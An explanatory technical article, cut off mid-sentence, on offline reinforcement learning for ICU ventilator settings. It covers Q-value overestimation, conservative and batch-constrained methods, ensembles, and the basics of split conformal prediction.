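# Conformal uncertainty bounds in reinforcement learning for intensive care, and the risks of acting on them

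## What does a ventilator policy decide, and how is it learned from patient records?

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past records to learn a policy, a rule for making sequential decisions, without trying anything out during learning. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied it to intensive care, where hospitals keep detailed records of what staff did for each patient and what happened next. There, the policy gives a treatment for each patient state. Some researchers now add conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out cases to attach a chosen error rate to a model's output. They hope that a doctor, or a machine acting alone, could then tell a well-supported recommendation from a poorly supported one. The leading example recommends settings for mechanical ventilators, which keep patients alive but can also injure them.

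### Three settings and the harm they can do

A ventilator delivers a controlled mixture of air and oxygen to the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough without help. Staff can adjust many settings on it, and most policies in this field set three of them.

Tidal volume is the volume of each breath. Clinicians scale it to ideal body weight, which they calculate from height and sex, because lung size increases with height. For a man 175 cm tall, the usual formula gives 50 + 0.91 × (175 − 152.4), or 70.6 kg, so a setting of 6 mL/kg means breaths of about 420 mL. PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs after the patient breathes out, measured in centimetres of water. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in, which is 21% for room air.

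Bad settings can damage the lung, which doctors call ventilator-induced lung injury. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* (Merola, Battaglini and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this happens. A breath that is too large overstretches the air sacs. The danger is greater in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure in which much of the lung has collapsed or filled with fluid. The whole breath then goes into the small part that still opens, called the "baby lung", and stretches it far more than it would stretch a healthy lung. Strong trial evidence supports smaller tidal volumes in ARDS. In 2000 the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, compared breaths of 6 and 12 mL/kg in ARDS patients, and the smaller breaths reduced mortality, as the review *Rheological Theory Applied to Mechanical Ventilation in Acute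 Respiratory Distress Syndrome* recounts.

PEEP can do harm if it is set too low or too high. If it is too low, weak parts of the lung collapse at the end of each breath and snap open at the start of the next, and the repeated shearing tears their lining. If it is too high, it overstretches the parts that were already open and raises the pressure in the chest, so less blood returns to the heart and the heart pumps less. Injured lung tissue also releases inflammatory molecules into the blood, which can harm the kidneys, liver and brain.

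Very high pressure can also rupture the lung and let air leak into the chest. Current practice is to keep the pressure at the end of an inward breath below 30 cm of water, though the review *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury* notes that this limit needs more study. When staff fix the tidal volume, they control this pressure only indirectly, because it depends on the volume, the PEEP and how stiff the patient's lungs are.

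The evidence on FiO2 is less clear. Too little oxygen leads to organ failure and death, and too much is toxic to the lungs and other organs, but doctors have no agreed best value for FiO2 or PEEP (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*). *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, a meta-analysis of nine randomised trials with 20,447 ventilated patients, found no substantial difference in 90-day mortality between lower and higher blood oxygen targets. So a policy that uses less oxygen than doctors do is not necessarily safer.

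### The decision problem

The approach began with sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy called the AI Clinician on hospital records. For each four-hour period, it recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In a separate set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the recommended doses. This is only suggestive, because doctors' doses may match the policy's most often in the patients who are easiest to treat.

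Three years later, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) applied this design to ventilators in a system named VentAI, described in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*. Later projects have kept much of VentAI's setup, including ConformalDQN, a ventilator system that Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024) presented in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*. ConformalDQN is the leading example of a treatment policy with conformal prediction built in.

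The mathematical frame is a Markov decision process, which has four ingredients besides the policy.

The *state* $s_t$ describes the patient at time $t$. Eghbali and colleagues divide the first 72 hours into four-hour windows, at most 18 per patient, and describe each window with 44 variables, including age, weight, vital signs, laboratory values and fluids. The variables do not include airway pressure or lung stiffness, although both are relevant to how much a given breath will stretch the lung.

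The *action* $a_t$ is a combination of the three settings. VentAI divides each setting into seven ranges:

| Level | Tidal volume (mL/kg) | PEEP (cmH2O) | FiO2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2.5 | 0–5 | 25–30 |
| 2 | 2.5–5 | 5–7 | 30–35 |
| 3 | 5–7.5 | 7–9 | 35–40 |
| 4 | 7.5–10 | 9–11 | 40–45 |
| 5 | 10–12.5 | 11–13 | 45–50 |
| 6 | 12.5–15 | 13–15 | 50–55 |
| 7 | above 15 | above 15 | above 55 |

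Three settings with seven levels each give 343 possible actions. Each action covers a range of values for each setting, and some of these ranges are wide. For the man of 175 cm, level 3 of tidal volume runs from about 350 to 530 mL, and level 7 of FiO2 includes both 60% and pure oxygen.

The *transition* $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action, so two patients with the same 44 numbers and the same settings face the same odds, whatever happened to them the day before. This assumption is an approximation for real patients.

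The *reward* $r_t$ scores what happened. At the end of the episode it is +1 if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 if not. A single score at the end gives an algorithm little to learn from, so Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added smaller rewards along the way. These come from a shortened version of APACHE II, a standard severity score in which higher means sicker. In the form that Eghbali and colleagues give, the reward for every window but the last is

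$$r_t = \lambda \cdot \frac{AP(s_t) - AP(s_{t+1})}{AP_{\max} - AP_{\min}}$$

where $AP$ is the severity score, the denominator is its full range, and $\lambda$ sets how much the smaller rewards count. If the patient improves, the score falls and the reward is positive. Kondrup and colleagues took FiO2 out of the score, so that a policy could not earn reward just by picking a normal-looking oxygen setting. What remains is temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, blood acidity, four laboratory values and a measure of consciousness. None of these directly measures oxygen in the blood or damage to the lung, so a setting that slowly injures the lung costs nothing until the injury shows up somewhere else.

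Other researchers have made these design choices differently. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2025) uses 196 actions, rewards rises in blood oxygen, and penalizes large breaths and high FiO2. Two policies trained on the same patients can therefore be optimized for different outcomes.

### How an algorithm learns the value of a setting

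The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one window later is multiplied by $\gamma$, a reward two windows later by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted total. Eghbali and colleagues and Kondrup and colleagues both chose $\gamma = 0.75$, which is low for a problem about survival. At the first decision of a full 18-window episode, the final +1 or −1 is multiplied by $0.75^{17}$, which is less than 0.01. Unless $\lambda$ is very small, early decisions in long episodes therefore depend mostly on short-term changes in the severity score.

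A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the estimated total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a policy. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right]$$

The value of a setting now is the reward over the next four hours plus the discounted value of the best setting available afterwards, averaged over the states the patient might end up in. If we knew $Q^*$, the best policy would be to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

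Nobody knows the transition probabilities for intensive-care patients. Q-learning gets around this by using recorded transitions one at a time. For each one it nudges the old estimate towards what the record suggests:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\left[\, r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the estimate. In an example with invented numbers, the current estimate for a patient's state and settings is 0.40. Over the next four hours the severity score falls by 3 points on a scale with a range of 30, so with $\lambda = 1$ the reward is 0.10. In the new state, the best of the 343 actions has an estimated value of 0.60. The target is then 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.55, which is 0.15 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.415.

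Suppose that the next window is the patient's last, that the doctors chose the action valued at 0.60, and that the patient died. There is no later state, so the target is just the reward of −1, and the estimate drops from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.60) = 0.44. When the algorithm returns to the earlier window, it uses this lower value to set a lower target there, provided no other action in the next window now ranks higher. After many passes through the data, deaths and survivals affect the value estimates all the way back to the first window.

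VentAI stored its estimates in a table. Peine and colleagues grouped all patient windows into 650 typical states, which with 343 actions gives 222,950 cells. Their test set, about a fifth of the data, held 36,225 treatment decisions, so the full dataset has roughly 180,000, fewer than one per cell. Doctors also do not spread their decisions evenly across the cells, so a great many cells must have had no data. Newer systems replace the table with a neural network, which takes the patient's variables directly and estimates values for combinations missing from the data by generalising from those present. Those estimates can be much too high, and the update rule uses the highest one.

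### Learning from what doctors did

In a video game, an algorithm that overestimates an action's value corrects the error by trying the action and lowering the estimate when the result is bad. In intensive care, this would mean testing doubtful settings on patients who might die of them. Kondrup and colleagues call such learning inefficient and unethical, and nobody in this literature proposes it. The algorithm instead learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The records don't include what would have happened under other settings.

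The recorded actions come from the behaviour policy, which is the way clinicians chose treatments. It is usually written $\pi_b(a \mid s)$, the probability that a clinician facing state $s$ picked action $a$. This policy blends the habits of many doctors and nurses over many years, and researchers have to estimate it, typically by training a model to predict the recorded action from the patient's state. Q-learning can in principle improve on the behaviour policy because it estimates each action's value from its consequences and does not assume the clinicians were right. But it can only learn about actions they tried, and in the data of Lee and colleagues, clinicians never used 32 of the 196 possible combinations.

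Most of the records come from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public database of patients at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, with names and real dates removed. VentAI and Kondrup's system, DeepVent, learned from the third edition, which covers 61,532 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. Eghbali and colleagues took 29,270 ventilated patients from the fourth. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version of the fourth edition, which covers 94,458 stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. The tables hold bedside observations, laboratory results, infusions, ventilator records and dates of death up to a year after discharge. The dates of death, which come partly from state registers, allow a reward to be based on 90-day survival even when patients die after going home.

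The hospital collected these data to treat patients, and research was secondary. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) warn in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that such data are often sporadic and noisy. Eghbali and colleagues fill in missing values from similar patients or carry an earlier measurement forward, so part of any "state" may be estimated rather than measured. The records also reflect how clinicians practised at the time. The average tidal volume in VentAI's training database was 8.3 mL/kg, while guidelines now recommend 6 mL/kg for ARDS and less than 8 mL/kg for other patients. VentAI recommended 5–7.5 mL/kg about three times as often as the clinicians had used it. Peine and colleagues concede that the gap between VentAI's choices and doctors' would probably shrink on newer data.

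### Judging a policy without using it

The same ethical objection rules out testing a new policy by trying it on patients. Researchers can instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how the policy would have done. Peine and colleagues used a method that gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled VentAI's recommendations. They estimated a return of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 (death) to +100 (survival). For two patients who had died, they estimated that VentAI's settings would have had returns of +96 and +98, but nobody can check those estimates.

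DeepVent and ConformalDQN rely on another method, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which fits a Q-function for the new policy $\pi$ to the records. FQE starts with any rough Q-function. In each round $k$, it computes a target $y = r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s', \pi(s'))$ for every recorded transition, where $\pi(s')$ is the action the new policy would take in the next state and $Q_{k-1}$ is the Q-function from the previous round. At the end of an episode, the target is just the final reward. FQE then trains a network $Q_k$ to predict these targets from the states and actions by minimizing the squared error, and repeats the process until the values settle. The policy's score is the average value of its chosen actions in the patients' first windows. FQE resembles Q-learning, but its target uses the value of the policy's chosen action instead of the maximum value over all actions. If the policy's choice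 in the earlier example had a value of 0.50 and the best action had 0.60, the FQE target would be 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.475, while the Q-learning target would be 0.55. The value of 0.50 is itself a guess when the policy prefers settings that clinicians seldom used.

Work since ConformalDQN has loosened some of these constraints. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) let a policy choose exact values for some settings instead of ranges. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a test of the policy on digital twins, which are physiological simulations fitted to data from real patients, so that bad settings can be found without putting patients at risk.

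## How do these policies avoid actions the records say little about?

Q-learning favours the setting with the highest estimated value, but when there are few records, the highest estimate is often wrong. Researchers had several methods for handling this before they added conformal prediction. Some methods lower the estimated values of rarely recorded settings during training, and others stop the policy from choosing those settings.

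### Why rarely used settings look too good

In an example with invented numbers, a patient is in the last four-hour window and only two settings are possible. Survival scores +1 and death −1. With breaths of 5–7.5 mL/kg, 75% of such patients survive, so the true value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. With breaths of 12.5–15 mL/kg, 65% survive, so the true value is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The records include 400 patients in this state who got the small breaths and four who got the large ones.

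The estimate from the 400 patients is close to 0.50, with a typical error of 0.04. The estimate for the large breaths comes from only four patients and has a typical error of 0.48. The chance that all four survive is 0.65⁴, or about 18%, and the estimated value is then the maximum of 1.00. In that case the policy picks the worse setting, with a predicted survival rate of 100%. Unlucky results don't offset this error, because if only one or two of the four survive, the estimate falls below 0.50 and the policy picks the small breaths, so the low estimate does no harm.

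The problem grows with the number of settings. If ten settings each had four patients and a true survival rate of 65%, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be 86%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a formula for a simple case. If $m$ actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and +1, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.99 for VentAI's 343. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that in another simple problem, with $k$ actions, $n$ episodes and reward noise $\sigma$, the overestimate is at least of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{k \log k}/\sqrt{n}$. Doubling the number of actions therefore requires more than twice as many episodes to keep this bound the same.

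Q-learning then spreads the error to earlier windows, because it computes each value from the values that follow (bootstrapping). With the discount factor of 0.75 and no reward in between, the target for the window before is 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.75. The true expected score for a patient who went on to get the large breaths would be 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. The error was 0.70 in the last window, 0.525 one window earlier and 0.39 two windows earlier. Discounting shrinks it, but Q-learning also takes a new maximum at each window, which adds a new error. Settings with plenty of records can now look too good as well, because they lead to this state. If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, but the errors are largest where there are the fewest records.

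Neural networks make this worse, since they produce a value even for a setting with no patients. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error and traces it to three causes: there may be no similar data, the few recorded outcomes may misrepresent the real odds, and training fits the situations common in the data, which may not be the ones the new policy reaches. In one experiment, two copies of an algorithm learned to control a simulated one-legged robot from the same data, which only one of them had collected. The other did much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken and its value estimates diverged, so records from excellent clinicians would not prevent the problem.

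The standard remedy in ordinary reinforcement learning is double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value. If one network overrates an action by chance, the other may give it a more realistic value. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that this brought value estimates on Atari video games much closer to the true values. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the usual neural-network version as only a partial fix. The method has a further weakness offline, because both networks learn from the same four lucky patients.

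### Too little data, or patients who differ

The 0.48 error in the example is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from too little data. It would shrink to 0.05 with 400 patients on large breaths. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the variability that remains with unlimited data. One in four patients on small breaths dies, and more records won't let a doctor predict which ones unless those records contain better information about each patient.

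Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, argue that clinicians should respond to the two differently. High epistemic uncertainty means that the recommendation is worth little. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the recommendation may be sound, but staff should watch the patient closely. To separate them, they train a network that predicts quantiles $y_i$ of the future reward, and they consider many parameter values $\theta$ that fit the data:

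$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i)\big]$$

Festor and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement between plausible networks about each quantile, and aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of the quantiles after averaging the networks. On sepsis records with 752 patient states and 25 dose combinations, epistemic uncertainty was high only in rarely visited states, as it should be. The researchers did not test whether the uncertain recommendations were also worse.

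Most of the methods that follow deal only with epistemic uncertainty. Several use how often clinicians took an action as a substitute for measuring it.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training objective. In its most common form, conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimizes

$$w\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

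where $y$ is the usual Q-learning target, $\hat\pi_b$ is the share of clinicians who chose each action, and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. (Papers usually write the weight as α, which means something else in conformal prediction.) The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it pushes down whichever actions currently have the highest values. The next term pushes up the actions in the records. The squared error is the ordinary Q-learning part. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, it anchors the values of well-recorded actions, so most of the downward push falls on the others.

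For a table of values in a single state, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - w\left[\frac{p(a)}{\hat\pi_b(a)} - 1\right], \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}}$$

An action loses value when its share under the Q-function, $p(a)$, is larger than its share among clinicians' choices. In the ventilator example, clinicians used the large breaths in 4 of 404 cases. With $w = 0.1$, the value of the large breaths falls from 1.00 to −0.89 and the value of the small breaths rises from 0.50 to 0.52, so the policy now correctly chooses the small breaths.

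But −0.89 is also far below the true value of 0.30. The calculation would be the same if all four patients had lived because large breaths save everyone in this state. CQL penalizes actions that are rare in the records. Rarity often accompanies epistemic uncertainty, but the penalty does not account for aleatoric uncertainty. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a variant, T-CQL, whose penalty increases with the network's estimated uncertainty about the patient's state.

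The value of 0.52 for small breaths is slightly too high, which is consistent with the theory. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $w$, the policy's *average* estimated value in each state is no higher than the true value, but they did not prove this for each action. Their proof covers tables, linear models and some neural networks, and they left deep networks in general for later work. In three simulated robot tasks, the values CQL predicted were 7 to 43 points below what the policy earned, so the bound held in practice there.

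Choosing the weight takes judgement, because the overestimates return if it is too small and the policy does little more than copy clinicians if it is too large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as the common range for a fixed weight and describes versions that adjust it during training.

### DeepVent

DeepVent was an early application of CQL to ventilation. Kondrup and colleagues added the CQL penalty to a double Q-network that used 36 patient variables and VentAI's 343 actions. They tried five penalty weights, chose 0.1, and compared the resulting network with the same network without the penalty.

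DeepVent mostly recommended a PEEP of 0–5 cmH2O and breaths of 5–7.5 mL/kg. The unpenalized network chose PEEP values as high as 15 cmH2O, which doctors rarely used, and often chose breaths above 15 mL/kg. This is good evidence that overestimation leads to dangerous advice on real ventilator data, and that the penalty prevents the most obvious cases.

Kondrup and colleagues also scored the policies with FQE, using only the final reward, so no true value could be above 1. DeepVent scored 0.743, a network trained to copy doctors scored 0.572, and the doctors scored 0.502. When trained without the smaller severity-score rewards, DeepVent scored 0.729. FQE's average values for the unpenalized network were above this limit of 1, and were higher still among outlier patients, the quarter of the sample with at least one starting measurement in the top or bottom 1%. DeepVent's average stayed below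 1 in both groups.

Kondrup and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepVent is reliable for unusual patients. That goes too far, because although values above 1 prove that something is wrong, a value below 1 can still be much too high. FQE, which produced the 0.743, can also overestimate badly when a policy departs from the data. DeepVent recommended similar settings for outliers and other patients, which could mean that it is stable or that it defaults to common settings regardless of the patient.

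### Keeping to what clinicians have done

A more direct approach is to rule out rare actions altogether. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a version of batch-constrained Q-learning for a fixed list of actions. A network first learns to predict what the clinicians would do. The policy may then choose an action only if

$$\frac{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \hat\pi_b(a' \mid s)} > \tau$$

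so its probability must be more than a fraction $\tau$ of the most popular action's. With $\tau = 0$ this is plain Q-learning, and with $\tau$ close to 1 it is imitation. In the example, the large breaths have a ratio of 4/400, so any threshold of 0.01 or more excludes them.

The rule applies both to choosing an action and to calculating the learning target. For the previous window, the maximum now covers only permitted actions, so the false value does not spread backward and the target is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 instead of 0.75.

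On Atari games, this method matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, with that policy's random moves removed, and it outperformed the other offline algorithms in the comparison. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as close to strong imitation. Like CQL, the method measures how common an action is in the records and doesn't measure either kind of uncertainty. It also depends on how well the first network predicts clinicians' actions, and those predictions are hardest to make for the unusual patients who most need protection.

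### Ensembles of Q-functions

An ensemble comes closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty. Several Q-networks start from different random values and train on the same data. They tend to agree where there are many records and to disagree where there are few. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use the lowest of the $N$ estimates in the learning target. If the estimates follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest is on average about

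$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The amount subtracted is 0.60 standard deviations for two networks, 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for 500. Suppose that the networks' estimates for the large breaths average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those for the small breaths average 0.50 with 0.04. With two networks the large breaths still win, by 0.70 to 0.48. With ten they lose, by 0.22 to 0.44. An ensemble can also accept a rare action if the networks agree on its value, which CQL and batch-constrained learning make difficult.

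The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Kumar and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 20 networks in their robot tasks, and even the lowest of the 20 estimates was thousands of points too high. An and colleagues got better results than CQL on similar tasks, but needed 500 networks for one task. They found that when the action changed, the networks' values tended to move in the same direction as one another, so the networks agreed about some actions outside the data. Adding a training term that discourages this similarity cut the number of networks needed to about a tenth. An ensemble's disagreement therefore depends on how its designers built it as well as on the data, and nothing in the method ties that disagreement to the actual size of the error.

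*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) applies an ensemble to sepsis treatment. Its method scores each dose by combining the dose's expected value with the probability that a clinician would choose it, then lowers the score for model uncertainty. In one patient who died, the model's uncertainty rose as the patient began to deteriorate, which is when staff would most want advice.

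### IntelliLung and the cost of cutting settings into levels

IntelliLung is a European project with 15 medical and technical partners. Yousuf and colleagues combined three databases from the United States and Europe, with 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. Their policies control six settings: ventilation mode, breathing rate, tidal volume, driving pressure (the pressure added to push air in), PEEP and FiO2. Mode has two options, and the other settings are continuous. The reward is based on days off the ventilator and how long blood oxygen, acidity and other measurements stay in safe ranges.

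Dividing each of the six settings into levels gives 26,880 possible combinations. Yousuf and colleagues kept the 1,870 that occur in the records, or about 7%. This rule is cruder than batch-constrained learning because a combination that doctors used for one kind of patient stays available for all patients. They then trained a CQL policy that assigns a value to each level of each setting and scores a combination by adding its six values. This approach needs far less data, but it cannot represent interactions between settings, such as the joint effect of tidal volume and PEEP on lung pressure.

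They also adapted two algorithms to work with exact numbers. HybridEDAC adapts the diversified ensemble of An and colleagues. HybridIQL adapts implicit Q-learning, which shifts the policy towards the better of the recorded actions and never uses the value of an unrecorded one. They scored each policy with FQE and measured how typical its choices were by their average log-likelihood under a model of the recorded states and actions. Higher values are better on both measures.

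| Policy | FQE score | Similarity to records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| HybridIQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL with levels | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| HybridEDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Policies score higher the more their actions differ from those in the records. Either these differences help patients or they inflate the score, and it is impossible to tell which from these data. Yousuf and colleagues think HybridIQL is the policy clinicians are most likely to accept.

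They also criticize a common safety check, used by Kondrup and colleagues, that compares the overall distribution of a policy's settings with that of the doctors' settings. The two distributions can look alike even when the policy gives the settings to the wrong patients. HybridEDAC's tidal volumes had a distribution similar to the doctors', but their similarity score, which takes into account the patient's state and the other settings, was −168.

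Yousuf and colleagues' main argument against levels is that someone must turn them back into numbers after training, because a policy that recommends "PEEP 5–7" doesn't give an exact setting. They took HybridIQL's exact choices, cut them into levels and turned them back into numbers. The similarity score fell from −0.38 to −36 when they used the most common value in each level, to −619 with the average value, and to −2,453 with a random value from the level. Discretization itself therefore caused a distribution shift, and FQE then diverged or badly overestimated for every method except using the most common value.

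Part of this drop may be harmless. Clinicians tend to use round numbers, so a statistical model could rate a PEEP of 6.3 as very unlikely even if it makes almost no difference to the lung. The argument is stronger for wide levels, such as VentAI's top level of FiO2. It also applies to any error rate computed for a level, because the level does not determine what the patient receives.

### Limiting states as well as actions

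Even a policy that takes only familiar actions can bring a patient into an unfamiliar state. A doctor might lower the oxygen once and then wait, while a policy lowers it at every step until the patient's condition is unlike any in the records. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that CQL never needs values for unfamiliar states during training, but that its policy may encounter them in use.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, limit both. They learn a model of how patients respond to treatment, and a classifier $\hat g$, the "guardian", that equals 1 when a pair of state and action lies outside the data and 0 otherwise. They then solve

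$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{\hat g} \le \bar c_{g}, \qquad V^\pi_{c_j} \le \bar c_j \ \text{ for each } j$$

Here $V^\pi_{r}$ is the policy's expected discounted reward, and $V^\pi_{\hat g}$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data. The remaining constraints limit medical harms $c_j$, in this case blood oxygen saturation below 92% and low urine output. These constraints matter because clinicians' records include unsafe treatment, which a policy that stays close to the records can repeat.

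They tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis. Without the guardian, their policy almost never agreed with clinicians. With it, estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for standard care. This is weak evidence of benefit, because no patient received the treatment and cutting mortality by more than three quarters by adjusting fluids and vasopressors would be extraordinary. Comparing results with and without the guardian is more informative. For CQL, adding the guardian raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91%, but it also raised estimated mortality slightly, from 4.9% to 5.5%.

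Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a policy that satisfies the constraints stays within the region covered by the records for a set number of steps with a chosen probability. This does not guarantee the patient's safety, because a patient can die in a state that the records cover well. The proof also assumes a particular polynomial classifier, but the experiments used a simpler kernel-based one.

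### Better values without an error rate

The weight $w$ in CQL, the threshold $\tau$ in batch-constrained learning and the number of networks $N$ in ensembles control how cautious each method is. None of them provides an error rate, such as a guarantee that a range misses the true value for at most 10 patients in 100. Researchers choose them by trying several values and comparing the results, often with FQE. A doctor who sees a penalized value of 0.52 for one setting and −0.89 for another can tell which setting the policy prefers, but not how often such preferences are wrong. Conformal prediction offers a stated error rate, though what the rate applies to depends on the quantity the designers choose to predict.

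However, applying a conformal filter to a finished Q-function does not change the learned values. In the ventilator example, the filter might rule out large breaths in the last window. But Q-learning has already used their value of 1.00 to compute the 0.75 for the window before, and that 0.75 can affect an earlier choice between two settings that both pass the filter. Only a change to the training itself, such as the CQL penalty or the batch-constrained target, corrects the 0.75.

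## What does a conformal bound guarantee?

Conformal prediction works with almost any model, including a bad one. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s. Their original version retrains the model for every possible answer in each new case, which is too slow for large neural networks. Most researchers now use split conformal prediction, a version from 2002 that trains the model once and sets some cases aside to measure its errors.

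### From 19 past errors to an interval

In an example with invented numbers, a model predicts the oxygen pressure in a patient's arterial blood four hours from now, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The researchers choose an error rate α of 0.1, so the intended coverage is 90%. They then take four steps:

1. They train the model $\hat f$ on one part of the records.
2. They apply it to a calibration set of $n$ other cases and give each case a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the prediction fits what happened. A simple score is the absolute error, $s(x,y) = |y - \hat f(x)|$, where $x$ is the patient's data and $y$ the true value.
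3. They sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, they form the set of all values whose score would not exceed the threshold: $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$.

With 19 calibration cases, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 19 errors, from smallest to largest, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19, 22 and 31 mmHg. The 18th is 22 mmHg, so the interval is always the prediction plus or minus 22 mmHg. If the model predicts 75 mmHg for a new patient, the interval runs from 53 to 97 mmHg.

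The same steps work for a classifier, which chooses among labels. Suppose a classifier gives probabilities for four causes of breathing failure: pneumonia, heart failure, a blood clot and asthma. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses 1 minus the probability of the true label as the basic score. If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every cause with a probability of at least 0.20. A patient with probabilities of 0.88, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 gets a set containing only pneumonia, while a patient with 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 gets pneumonia and heart failure.

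A set can also be empty. With a threshold of 0.50, no cause would qualify for the second patient. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study in which each prediction had two possible answers, replaced every empty set with one containing both.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof requires the 19 calibration patients and the new patient to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the 20 of them would not change their joint probability. Because the model is already fixed, their 20 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new patient's score equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest).

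The interval contains the true value exactly when the new patient's score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score has one of the ranks from 1 to 18, and the probability of that is 18/20, or 90%. In general,

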